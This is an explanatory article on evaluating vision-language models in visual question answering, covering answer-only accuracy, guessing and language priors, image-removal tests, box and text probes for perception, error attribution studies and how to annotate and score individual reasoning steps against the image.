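# Scoring reasoning steps instead of final answers in visual question answering

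## What a visual question answering benchmark scores, and what a right answer leaves open

Visual question answering is the task of giving a text answer to a question about an image. Researchers use it to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Each test item consists of an image, a question and an answer key, which lists the answer or answers counted as correct. Multiple-choice items also have a list of options. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such items, and its main result is usually accuracy, the share of items on which a model's final answer matches the key. Under this answer-only scoring, a model that misreads the image but still gives the right answer gets full credit. For that reason, some researchers have begun to score each step of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer by checking it against the image.

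Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set the pattern for marking answers. They gathered some 760,000 questions about photographs and clip-art scenes and asked ten people to answer each one. An open-ended answer earns

accuracy = min(n/3, 1),

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, so agreement with three of the ten earns full marks and agreement with one earns a third. In the multiple-choice version the model picks from 18 candidates. Part of the appeal was that a program can do the marking: 89.32% of the answers about photographs are a single word.

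Newer benchmarks often allow longer answers, but they may still score only the answer and not the reasoning behind it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 tasks about things people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. A second model, Claude Opus 5, checks each free-form answer against a short list of criteria for that task. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models tested, used an average of 2,896 tokens (word fragments) per task to think and 40 to answer, and the criteria apply only to the answer.

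A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A trajectory is that reasoning divided into ordered steps, together with the final answer. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a system as mapping an image v and a question q to an answer y. A system that reasons explicitly passes through steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ on the way. The survey divides visual reasoning into perception, which extracts objects, attributes and relations from the image, and logical reasoning, which draws conclusions from them.

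The same division works for single steps. A perception step, such as "bar A reaches 40", states what the image shows. An inference step, such as "40 minus 25 is 15", derives something from earlier steps or from knowledge and makes no new claim about the image. A reader needs the image to check a perception step but not to check the subtraction.

### A right answer from two wrong readings

Here is an invented example. A bar chart shows A = 40 and B = 25, and the question asks for the difference. A model writes:

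1. Bar A reaches 45.
2. Bar B reaches 30.
3. 45 − 30 = 15.

The model's final answer is 15, which matches the key, but both perception steps are false. The inference step follows correctly from the two readings, and the errors cancel in the subtraction because they are equal. If a model reads every bar too high by some amount e, then (40 + e) − (25 + e) = 15 whatever e is. If the question had been about the sum, the same readings would have given 75 instead of 65, and the benchmark would have marked the answer wrong. The right answer is therefore good evidence that the model got the difference right but very poor evidence that it read the two values correctly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model to copy charts into a spreadsheet.

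A model can answer correctly even when its stated reasoning contradicts the answer. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks which of three game consoles in an image is the smallest. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small open model, correctly chose the middle console but said it was larger than the others. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) also found perception errors in 29.0% of the annotated correct responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

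### Other routes to the right answer

Errors that cancel at least require the model to look at the chart. A model can also be right without using the image at all, and the plainest way is to guess among the options. Suppose a model can really solve a share p of the items and picks at random among k options on the rest. Then

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k.

With p = 0.6 and k = 4, accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.70. Guesses account for 0.10 of this, so one in seven correct answers is a guess. The proportion is higher for weaker models. With p = 0.2, accuracy is 0.40 and half the correct answers are guesses.

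Solving the formula for p gives p = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1), which turns 0.70 back into 0.6. This corrects the total but does not identify which correct answers were guesses. It also assumes that a model picks at random from all k options whenever it cannot solve an item. If p is still 0.6 but the model can rule out two of the four options on every item it cannot solve, its accuracy will be 0.80, and one in four of its correct answers will be a guess. Applying the correction with k = 4 would then put p at 0.73, well above the true value of 0.6.

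A model can also answer some questions from common knowledge, without using the picture. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) found an item that asks for the capital of Nebraska. Because the question names the state, the picture isn't needed, and they suggest asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead. Sometimes the wording gives the answer away, as in their example "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Wording can also give a statistical clue that is hard to notice in any single item, when questions phrased a certain way have one answer much more often than others. And a model may have memorised the answer after seeing the item in training, in which case even a well-written question doesn't test whether it can interpret the picture.

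### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound steps

Call the steps of a trajectory sound if every perception step is true of the image and every inference step follows from what it rests on. Crossing this with the correctness of the answer gives four combinations, here for the bar chart:

| | Sound steps | Unsound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Reads 40 and 25, subtracts, answers 15 | Reads 45 and 30, subtracts, answers 15 |
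| Wrong answer | Reads 40 and 25, subtracts to get 15, then selects the option "25" | Reads 45 and 25, subtracts, answers 20 |

Answer-only scoring separates the rows of this table and merges the columns.

A model can reason soundly and still be marked wrong, either because it slips at the last step or because the test item is defective. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and found 695 that no model ever got right. They inspected these manually and found that 27.8% were defective because the key was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the marking program failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

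The score also doesn't show why an answer is wrong. If one model misreads 40 as 45, correctly subtracts 25 and answers 20, and another reads both numbers correctly but adds them and answers 65, the benchmark gives both zero. When Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause, 53% were failures of perception, 41% were failures to infer something the image does not directly show (such as a motive or an earlier event), and only 5% were failures to reason from facts the model had right. The perception share is striking because the benchmark's designers had excluded every task that a sharp close-up would be enough to solve. The low share for reasoning is less surprising, since they had also excluded calculation and specialist knowledge, and a benchmark of geometry problems could well give a different split. Causes can also occur together. Kanade and Ganu found perception errors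 and reasoning errors in equal proportion in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong responses.

### Language priors and answering without the image

Researchers have suspected since the first large datasets that models can score well without using the image. They may rely on a language prior, a regularity in questions and their answers that allows a model to predict the answer from the words alone. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues reported that people scored 40.81% when they saw only the question and 83.30% when they also saw the photograph, a difference of about 42 points. A neural network that received only the question scored 50.39% on the open-ended task. Their best network, which also received the image, scored 57.75%, about 7 points higher.

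In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) described some of these priors. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scored 87%. This happened because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless there is one.

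To address this, they rebalanced the dataset. For each question, they showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong. The balancing was imperfect, because workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the original. Still, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old data, fell from 60.36% on the old items to 54.22% on the balanced ones, and a question-only network fell from 48.21% to 41.40%.

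The problem returned with large language models, which have far more knowledge than the networks of 2016. Chen and colleagues gave text-only models the questions from six popular benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% with no image, compared with 22.1% for random choice. The vision version of the same model scored 44.4% with the images. Items that at least six of eight text-only models answered correctly made up 57.2% of ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and 46.2% of AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

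They also suspected that test items had leaked into training data, because Sphinx-X-MoE, a vision-language model, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. This evidence is weakened by the language model's score rising to 35.1% with two worked examples in the prompt, which suggests that perhaps half of the gap reflects familiarity with the format. Their benchmark, MMStar, keeps 1,500 items that passed both a text-only filter and human review.

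The problem persists in later models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, though some of that came from chance. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 four-option questions (48%) correctly without images. By the guessing formula, it could still answer about 31% of the items from text. The models' reasoning seldom mentioned that the image was missing. Instead, it described an image and read just like reasoning about a real one, so a fluent trajectory does not prove that a model used an image.

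Estimates of how many items are answerable from text depend heavily on the counting rule. Yuan and colleagues averaged the accuracy of five small models over eight attempts each and discarded an item if the average passed 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of their pool. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, report that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of questions from ten domains. This criterion is much looser, since at least one of five models guessing at random on a four-option item will be right 76% of the time. Their breakdown by domain is more informative. Having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

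Researchers can write questions that need the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a set on which six open models scored only 1–9% without the image. When Guo and colleagues withheld the image or video from their tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and most of its remaining successes were on questions with two possible answers.

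None of this would catch the error in the bar chart example, though. That model used the image, so it would fail without the chart, as it should. A balanced pair wouldn't reveal the error either. Given a second chart with A = 50 and B = 25, a model that reads every bar 5 too high gets 55 and 30, and still answers with the correct difference of 25.

Someone has to ask about the bars to catch it. *MMEvalPro* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with 2,138 items from MMMU, ScienceQA and the mathematics benchmark MathVista. Annotators added two questions to each item, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge the solution needs. The main measure, Genuine Accuracy, counts an item only if the model gets all three questions right. GPT-4o scored 64.71% on the original questions and 30.06% on Genuine Accuracy, while graduate students scored 72.74% and 62.89%.

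Requiring three right answers lowers anyone's score, so the size of GPT-4o's drop overstates its trouble with seeing. A comparison within the MMMU items avoids this problem. GPT-4o passed 63.1% of the perception questions overall and 63.3% of those belonging to items it had answered correctly, so a correct answer was almost no evidence that it could read the figure. Students passed 80.7% overall and 93.6% for items they had answered correctly.

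The added questions are also limited because the model answers them separately. They test whether it can read the figure when asked directly, but a model that answers 40 for bar A may still have written 45 while working out the difference.

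## How often correct answers hide a failure to see

The extra questions in MMEvalPro expose a gap between answering correctly and perceiving correctly, but someone has to write them for every item. A team deciding whether to pay for step labels can get a quicker estimate of how many correct answers hide a failure of perception by asking the model to point to the evidence. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with two extra prompts per item, using annotations that public datasets already contain. The method doesn't require the model's weights, so it also works on models available only through an interface.

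### Two probes and five outcomes

In the box probe, the model must draw a box around every instance of the object named in the question. If the question is whether an object is present, a box is correct when its intersection over union with the annotated object (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) is at least 0.5. If the object is absent, the correct response is to draw nothing. For a counting question, the number of boxes must equal the true count. A model can recall that pigs have four legs without looking at the image, but to draw the boxes it must choose a location for each one. The counting rule doesn't check those locations, so four misplaced boxes would still pass.

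In the text probe, the model gets the same question with a written description in place of the image. A model that answers correctly from the description can do the reasoning once it has the facts. The probe is informative for geometry problems but nearly uninformative for counting questions, where the description states the count and both models in the main study scored 100%.

Those models are Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, two small open models from 2025. The table breaks down their answers at the setting that uses the least compute. In this setting, the model answers without a chain of thought and receives the image as at most 256 visual tokens (the pieces into which it encodes a picture). V* has 191 questions about small objects in large images. BEAF asks which objects are present in photographs and in copies with one object edited out. VLMs-are-Biased has 332 counting questions about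 altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg.

| Outcome, % of questions | V*, Qwen | V*, InternVL | BEAF, Qwen | BEAF, InternVL | VLMs-are-Biased, Qwen | VLMs-are-Biased, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: right answer, right boxes | 22.5 | 0.5 | 75.4 | 48.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Right without seeing: right answer, wrong boxes | 36.6 | 52.4 | 10.7 | 35.5 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
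| See error: wrong answer, wrong boxes | 38.2 | 47.1 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 69.3 | 88.6 |
| Seen but not used: wrong answer, right boxes | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 | 3.6 |

The fifth outcome is a think error, in which the boxes are right but the model answers wrongly from both the image and the text. VLMs-are-Biased had none. Ding and colleagues didn't run the text probe on V* or BEAF, so any think errors there are counted in the bottom row.

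On V*, Qwen answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, but it gave both a correct answer and a correct location for only 22.5%. For another 36.6%, its answer was correct but its location was not. Those are 70 of its 113 correct answers, or 62%. On BEAF, the same share was 12% for Qwen and 42% for InternVL. On VLMs-are-Biased, few correct answers could hide a failure to see, because Qwen answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly and InternVL 7.8%.

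### Can a model see what it cannot box?

InternVL's result on V* is a reason to doubt the box probe. The model located only one of 191 targets (0.5%) but answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, which by the probe's measure means that it got 99% of its correct answers without seeing the target. Yet it scored only 35.1% without an image, so the image added almost 18 points. With a larger budget (1,792 visual tokens for most images), its accuracy rose to 69.6%, while the share of targets it located rose only to 2.1%. A model that couldn't see the targets would not gain 17 points from a sharper picture of them. The probe therefore measures skill at drawing boxes as well as sight, and for InternVL on V* it seems to measure mostly skill at drawing boxes.

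Part of the difficulty may be the overlap threshold, which is harsh on small objects. If a box of exactly the right size is off to one side by a distance d, and the object is w wide, then

intersection over union = (w − d)/(w + d),

which drops below 0.5 once d exceeds w/3. Being 8 pixels off is enough to fail on an object 21 pixels wide, but on one 300 pixels wide the overlap would still be 0.95. Near misses probably don't explain InternVL's result, however. Ding and colleagues also gave each model an enlarged crop around its own box, at twice the box's size, which should rescue a box that is only slightly off. With boxes from the larger budget, this took Qwen from 82.7% to 88.5% on V*, while InternVL went from 69.6% to 67.0%.

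The probe is more informative about Qwen. Qwen correctly answered 43 of the 48 questions where its boxes were correct (90%) and 70 of the other 143 (49%). Without the image, it scored 33.0%. Correct boxes therefore go with correct answers. But Qwen still did better on the questions where its boxes failed than it would have done without the image, so it probably saw some of those targets.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose that a share u of the 143 questions are true failures to see, which Qwen answers at its no-image rate of 33%, and that it saw the target in the rest and answers them at 90%. Then

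0.49 = 0.33u + 0.90(1 − u),

which gives u ≈ 0.72, or about 103 questions. Qwen would get about 34 of these right. That is 18% of all questions instead of 36.6%, and 30% of its correct answers instead of 62%. The correction assumes that the targets Qwen saw but couldn't box were as easy as the ones it boxed. They were probably smaller and harder, in which case the true figure is lower still. The same correction isn't possible for InternVL, because one located target says nothing useful about its accuracy when it sees.

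"Right without seeing" should therefore be read as "right without a correct box", and it will usually overstate how often the model fails to see. An easy way to find out by how much is to ask the model to box some large, obvious objects, since failures there would point to trouble with drawing boxes.

The figure also depends on the setting, not just the model. With the larger budget, Qwen located 69.1% of the V* targets instead of 25.1%, and its accuracy rose from 59.2% to 82.7%. Even if every located target led to a correct answer, at least 13.6% of the questions must have been answered correctly without a correct box. That minimum is far below 36.6%. A team that plans to run a model at full resolution shouldn't estimate this share from thumbnails.

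### When the answer ignores what the model located

On VLMs-are-Biased, Qwen drew the right number of boxes but then gave the wrong count for 26.5% of the questions (bottom row of the table). In one example, its boxes match the altered number of legs on a pig, but its answer is the usual number.

Ding and colleagues measure how common this is with pairs of images that share a question, such as an altered picture and its original. Write C(v, q) for the model's answer to question q about image v, and A(v, q) for the boxes it draws. For a pair of images v and v′,

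USE = P( C(v, q) ≠ C(v′, q) | A(v, q) differs from A(v′, q) ).

USE is the share of pairs with differing boxes on which the model's answer differs too. If the boxes differ on 60 of 100 pairs and the answer also differs on 45 of those 60, USE is 75%. The other 40 pairs are excluded because the boxes give no sign that the model detected the change. On BEAF, boxes count as different when the model draws at least one in the original photograph and none in the copy without the object. On VLMs-are-Biased, they count as different when the number of boxes changes.

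Both images get the same question, so bias from its wording pushes both answers the same way and can't make them differ. The measure also needs no answer key. However, a change from one wrong count to another still registers as use of the image, and a model that answered yes/no questions by tossing a coin would score 50%.

When answering directly, Qwen had a USE rate of 92.2% on a subset of BEAF, and InternVL had 78.0%. On NaturalBench, where two photographs call for opposite answers to the same question, the rates were 85.0% and 67.8%. NaturalBench has no object boxes, so the comparison there relies on what the model answers from its own descriptions. On VLMs-are-Biased, the rates were only 10.9% for Qwen and 24.6% for InternVL. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B reached 19.6%, and a chain of thought raised the smaller models' rates only to 13.6% and 30.4%.

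Putting the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question worked much better, with USE rates between 60.9% and 65.2% for the three models, but it only helps if the boxes are right. With the larger image budget, Qwen's accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 8.1% to 29.8%, while InternVL, whose boxes were rarely right, fell from 10.5% to 7.2%. On BEAF, Qwen sometimes drew a box where an object had been before the edit. It answered 46.7% of these questions correctly when asked directly and none after being shown its own boxes.

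These pairs also reveal a weakness in the no-image tests that researchers have relied on since 2015: removing the image can change a model's answer even when the model wasn't counting what the image showed. When Ding and colleagues replaced each picture in VLMs-are-Biased with a plain grey one, Qwen's answer changed 94.6% of the time. Yet Qwen gave the familiar count on 75.9% of the altered items with the image and on only 16.6% without it. The picture of a pig triggers the answer "four legs", so removing the picture also removes the bias.

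### Reading correct responses by hand

A correct box doesn't show that the model read its contents correctly either. The bar-chart model that reads every bar 5 too high could draw correct boxes around both bars, and the box probe would classify its answer as genuine.

In the preliminary study for *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu tested whether models read pictures correctly. They used 150 puzzles in the style of IQ tests, 135 from the benchmark LogicVista and 15 from MathVista. The puzzles use simple shapes and need little specialist knowledge, which makes it easier to tell whether a model misread a shape or lacked a fact. For each puzzle, they wrote a perception question about the same picture, such as how many triangles it contains. They prompted several models to answer the two questions separately, with a chain of thought each time. Some models solved the puzzle but failed the perception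 question.

They also read the responses of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and marked each error as one of perception, reasoning or arithmetic. The model solved 41% of the puzzles. Of its correct responses, 29.0% had a perception error, which is the figure people quote, but only 54.8% had no errors at all. So about one correct response in six had a reasoning or arithmetic error but no perception error, and checking only for perception errors would have missed these.

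The sample is small: the model answered about 62 of the 150 puzzles correctly (41%), and 18 of those responses (29.0%) had the problem. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 19% to 41%. This shows that the problem was common for this model on these puzzles, but the interval is too wide for a comparison with another model unless the difference is very large. The puzzles were also hard for this model, and a model that solves 90% of a benchmark may well have the problem in a smaller share of its correct answers.

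Still, this is probably the best low-effort estimate for a team to copy, because it is based on the steps that step labels would cover. If the true rate is near 30%, reading about 80 random correct responses gives a margin of plus or minus 10 percentage points, and reading about 320 gives plus or minus 5. One or two people can read 80 responses in a few days. The box probe covers every item and needs only an extra prompt, but its errors don't average out with more items, so it makes sense to check it against the hand-read sample before relying on it.

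The question format also affects the estimate. When Kanade and Ganu turned an open-ended perception task into multiple choice, accuracy rose from 23.19% to 41.80%. They attribute the rise to cues in the format. But if there were four options, random guessing on the questions otherwise missed would raise accuracy to 42.4%, which could explain the whole increase.

### How researchers assign causes to wrong answers

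Wrong answers indicate how much of a model's trouble is with perception, and therefore what step labels are likely to find, though they don't count toward the share of correct answers that hide a failure to see. The published figures look fairly consistent, with perception responsible for half or more of the errors, but they depend heavily on how the researchers assigned causes.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, studied puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where the solver must infer a rule from a few example pictures and apply it to a new one. They read the reasoning of GPT-4o and of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and divided each solution into four stages: perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the new picture and applying the rule. They assigned each failure to the earliest stage that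 went wrong. They report that about 80% of failures came from perception. In the ordinary setting, where the model goes straight from pictures to answer, their counts add up to 103 perception failures out of 120, or 86%.

The earliest-stage rule favours perception, since perceiving the examples comes first. If a model misreads the examples and would also have failed to find the puzzle's pattern, only the perception failure is counted. The paper's own experiment gives some idea of how often this happens. The model described each picture separately, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the pattern across pictures, and then attempted the same puzzles with the descriptions added. GPT-4o's success rate on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, rose from 8.05% to 20.13%. In the hand-read samples from all three puzzle sets, perception failures fell from 103 to 62, but reasoning failures rose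 from 17 to 34, offsetting 17 of the 41 perception failures removed. Fixing perception therefore helped much less than "80% of failures" would suggest.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, from October 2026, analyzes 8,573 failures by much newer models but has weaker evidence about each one. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 choose one primary cause from a list of eleven, with a further label for responses that gave no definite answer. Claude had to infer the cause from the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, which was often a single sentence. It did not have the picture or the tested model's reasoning.

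In one of the published failures, the question was what would need to happen to an object for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol replied that it would need power and a program to turn its wheels. According to the reference answer, the object is a robot lying upside down, and someone has to flip it over first. It is hard to tell from GPT-6 Sol's reply whether it failed to notice that the robot was upside down or noticed but didn't think it relevant.

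The share of failures attributed to perception also depends on how missed cues are classified. The 53% for perception leaves out "missed the decisive cue", which accounts for another 21% of failures and which Guo and colleagues count as a failure to infer what the image doesn't directly show. Including it would raise perception to 74%. At least some of these failures may belong under perception. When Guo and colleagues ran four models as agents with tools for inspecting the images, missed cues fell by 29%, from 154 to 110, while misidentified objects fell by 19%. A cue that a model finds by looking again was presumably visible in the image. Cases of mistaking a 2D overlap for 3D alignment hardly changed, going from 102 to 101. On still images alone, perception made up 66% of failures even without the missed cues, while most failures on video involved things not directly shown.

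Instead of judging the cause from what a model wrote, researchers can change one ability and see which failures go away. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, call their version of this Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). They start from the items that a model gets wrong. To test perception, a stronger model describes the image without knowing the question, and the original model tries again with that description. To test reasoning, the original model writes the description and the stronger model answers from it. If F is the set of failures, P the failures that better descriptions fix and R the failures that better reasoning fixes, then

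perceptual headroom = |P|/|F| and reasoning headroom = |R|/|F|.

The two sets can overlap, so these shares don't have to add up to 100%. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU, perceptual headroom was 46% and reasoning headroom 57%. The published ratios imply that about 32% of its failures could be fixed by either a better description or a stronger reasoner, 14% only by a better description, 25% only by a stronger reasoner, and 29% by neither. For that 32%, there is no single right answer to whether perception or reasoning was the cause, because a large enough improvement in either can make up for weakness in the other.

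Across 17 benchmarks, the four models tested had an average perceptual headroom of 43% to 48% and an average reasoning headroom of 33% to 43%. The comparison is tilted towards perception, because the original model gets up to four tries to fix a failure (two stronger models' descriptions, each with and without the image), while the reasoning test allows only two. The reasoning test also counts only items that the stronger model can solve from the image. On four-option questions, four independent random guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time. The real tries are neither random nor independent, but some of the perceptual headroom is probably luck.

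The differences between benchmarks are more useful than the averages. On MathVista, known as a reasoning benchmark, all four models had more perceptual headroom than reasoning headroom. Qwen3-VL-4B had 15% perceptual headroom and 6% reasoning headroom, so neither better descriptions nor better reasoning fixed most of its failures. On MME, a broad test of perception and cognition, the smallest Qwen model gained more from better reasoning (70% against 55%), while Gemma-3-27B gained more from better descriptions (79% against 51%). Because models differ even on the same benchmark, a team can't use another model's results to estimate the headroom of its own.

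### The strongest current models

The evidence so far on correct answers comes from small open models or a 2024 model. For the strongest models of late 2026, one of the more demanding tests of image reading is VIALS, a set of 161 tasks that Lau, Udumulla and colleagues collected from working life science. The tasks use images such as gel blots, microscopy and plasmid maps as they appear in the lab rather than in textbooks. Artificial Analysis ran these tasks independently in November 2026 (*VIALS-AA*, 2026). Each model had tools for running code and inspecting images, tried every task three times, and got credit for a task only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

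Requiring three right answers removes most lucky guesses. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 45%. However, a model that misreads an image the same way every time and still reaches the right answer will pass all three times. VIALS-AA scores only answers, so it doesn't measure how many correct ones hide a misreading.

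One published example shows how a hidden failure could arise. The task is to find protein spot 22 on a gel and give its molecular weight range, which is 40–50 kDa (kilodaltons, a unit of molecular mass). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns, measured the positions of the reference bands and calculated that the faint spot lay at about 48.7 kDa. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, but it apparently relied on the printed label "22" and the arrow beside it instead of the spot, and answered 50–70 kDa.

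Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the label's position as 53.0 kDa and the arrow tip's as 49.7 kDa. A model that mistook the arrow tip for the spot and measured it accurately would therefore also have answered 40–50 kDa and received full credit.

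## Recording each step and the part of the image it relies on

To catch a model that measures the arrow tip instead of the protein spot, a team needs to record where the spot is and what it shows. For the bar chart, the team needs to record where the two bars are and how high they reach. Before annotating, the team has to decide whose steps to annotate, where one step ends, how to tag different kinds of step, how to link a step to the image, and how to show that one step builds on another.

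### Annotating the question or the response

Annotators can either write one reference solution per question, which is an annotated sequence of correct steps from the image to the answer, or label the steps that each model writes. With 500 questions and ten models, they would need to write 500 solutions or label 5,000 trajectories. Most published benchmarks use reference solutions. The main weakness of reference solutions is that a model can reach the answer by another valid route. If the bar chart has gridlines every 5 units, a model could count three spaces between the tops of the bars and answer 15 without reading either value. A program that looks for the step "bar A reaches 40" wouldn't find it, even though the model's reasoning is correct.

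Labelling a model's own steps avoids this problem and catches errors that nobody anticipated, but the labelling must be repeated for every new model. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues take this approach to perception steps in *Journey Before Destination*, checking them against the image without a reference solution.

Even experts can disagree about the right sequence of reasoning steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the 235 tasks in *Sci-MMR* from figures in research papers, and they caution that each solution is only one plausible reconstruction of a paper's argument. The facts in the image are more stable. Bar A reaches 40 whichever model is being tested, so a team can record locations and true values once per question and reuse them to label any model's steps.

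### Dividing and tagging the steps

A step should make one claim that can be true or false by itself. "Bar A reaches 45 and bar B reaches 25, so the difference is 20" contains two readings and a subtraction. If only the reading of bar A is wrong, an annotator who treats the sentence as one step has to mark all of it wrong, and the correct reading of bar B isn't recorded. How the sentence is split also changes the score, since it counts as either one error in one step or one error in three. Scores for two models are therefore comparable only if both models' responses are split into steps by the same rule.

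In *UltraVR*, a benchmark of very large images such as aerial photographs and pathology slides, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write every step as a question with its own answer. In *VER-Bench*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pair each visual clue with the reasoning that draws on it, which separates what the image shows from what follows from it. For Sci-MMR, experts rewrote each piece of evidence as a cautious statement of something directly observable, to keep conclusions out of the perception steps.

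Each step also needs to be labeled as perception or inference. UltraVR has five finer labels: evidence grounding (finding the relevant region), local perception, quantification, evidence integration and decision inference. Most of these are clearly either perception or inference, but quantification includes both counting things in the image and calculating differences. All three steps in the bar-chart example could be labeled quantification, although two are misreadings and the other is a correct subtraction. A team that wants a separate error rate for perception would have to split quantification into two labels.

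### Boxes, masks and values

An evidence link ties a step to what it relies on in the image. The simplest kind is a box, which takes only four numbers. Boxes work well for bars but badly for thin or slanting objects. A wire 5 pixels wide that runs diagonally across a 100-by-100 box fills about 7% of it, and the rest is background. In *DRAGON*, Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) box the evidence in charts, maps, circuit drawings and other diagrams, and they acknowledge this limit for wires, curved connectors and long arrows.

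*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses pixel masks, which mark exactly which pixels belong to the evidence but take more work to make. The segmentation program SAM3 often failed to isolate the intended object from a text description or to separate fine parts such as the organelles of a cell, so annotators drew or corrected many masks by hand.

A box or mask gives a location in the image, and a transcribed value gives the content, such as "40" for a bar or "standing" for a person. It makes sense to record both, because a location alone omits the content, and a value alone could have come from the wrong bar or from a caption.

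### Which steps depend on which

Sci-MMR records dependencies most explicitly. Each task comes with an argument graph, in which arrows run from image regions to statements of evidence, and from evidence and background knowledge to claims. Claims can support further claims, but the arrows never form a loop, so every conclusion traces back to the image or to a cited source. For the bar chart, arrows would run from each bar to its reading and from each reading to the difference.

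These arrows let an annotator separate an error from its consequences. If a model misreads bar A as 45 and correctly reads bar B as 25, it will get a difference of 20. That number is wrong, but the subtraction is right, so the trajectory contains one error rather than two.

### The full record for the bar chart

Suppose the chart is 400 pixels wide and 300 tall, and one unit on the value axis takes up 4 pixels. Each box lists the left, top, right and bottom edges, measured from the top left corner. The question asks for the difference between A and B, the answer key is 15, and the model's answer is 15. The rest of the record looks like this:

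| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text | Bar A reaches 45 | Bar B reaches 30 | 45 − 30 = 15 |
| Type | Perception | Perception | Inference |
| Evidence box | (100, 100, 160, 260) | (220, 160, 280, 260) | None |
| True value | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Model's value | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Depends on | None | None | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Step label | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

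A reader can find the error only by comparing the model's values in steps 1 and 2 with the true values. Once both readings are marked incorrect, the "depends on" field shows that the right answer was based on them.

### Scoring the links

If a model gives its own boxes, a program can compare them with the annotated ones, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which the box probe also uses. The box for bar A is 60 pixels wide and 160 tall, an area of 9,600. Suppose the model's box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 45 × 160 = 7,200 pixels and together cover 9,600 + 9,600 − 7,200 = 12,000, so the IoU is 7,200 / 12,000 = 0.6, which passes the common threshold of 0.5.

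However, misreading a bar's height barely changes the overlap. If the model thinks bar A reaches 45 and draws its box to that height, the box is 180 pixels tall instead of 160, and the IoU is 160/180 = 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, a box drawn to any height from 20 to 80 would pass.

Some models zoom in on part of an image by cropping it, and a useful crop often includes some surroundings. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, allow for this in ViEBench, a benchmark of 200 questions about tiny details in photographs. They divide the area shared by the crop and the annotated box by the area of whichever is smaller. This is much more lenient than IoU. A crop that kept the entire bar chart would get a perfect score of 1 because it contains all of bar A, although its IoU is only 9,600/120,000 = 0.08.

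Most questions worth asking need more than one region, and then the way of combining overlaps matters. Suppose a model boxes bar A perfectly and ignores bar B, whose box has an area of 6,000. DRAGON's measures would give:

- a best-pair IoU of 1.0, because one of the model's boxes matches an annotated box exactly
- a merged-region IoU of 9,600/15,600 = 0.62, which treats all the boxes on each side as one shape
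- a recall of 0.5, because the model found one of the two required boxes
- a precision of 1.0, because the model drew no useless boxes.

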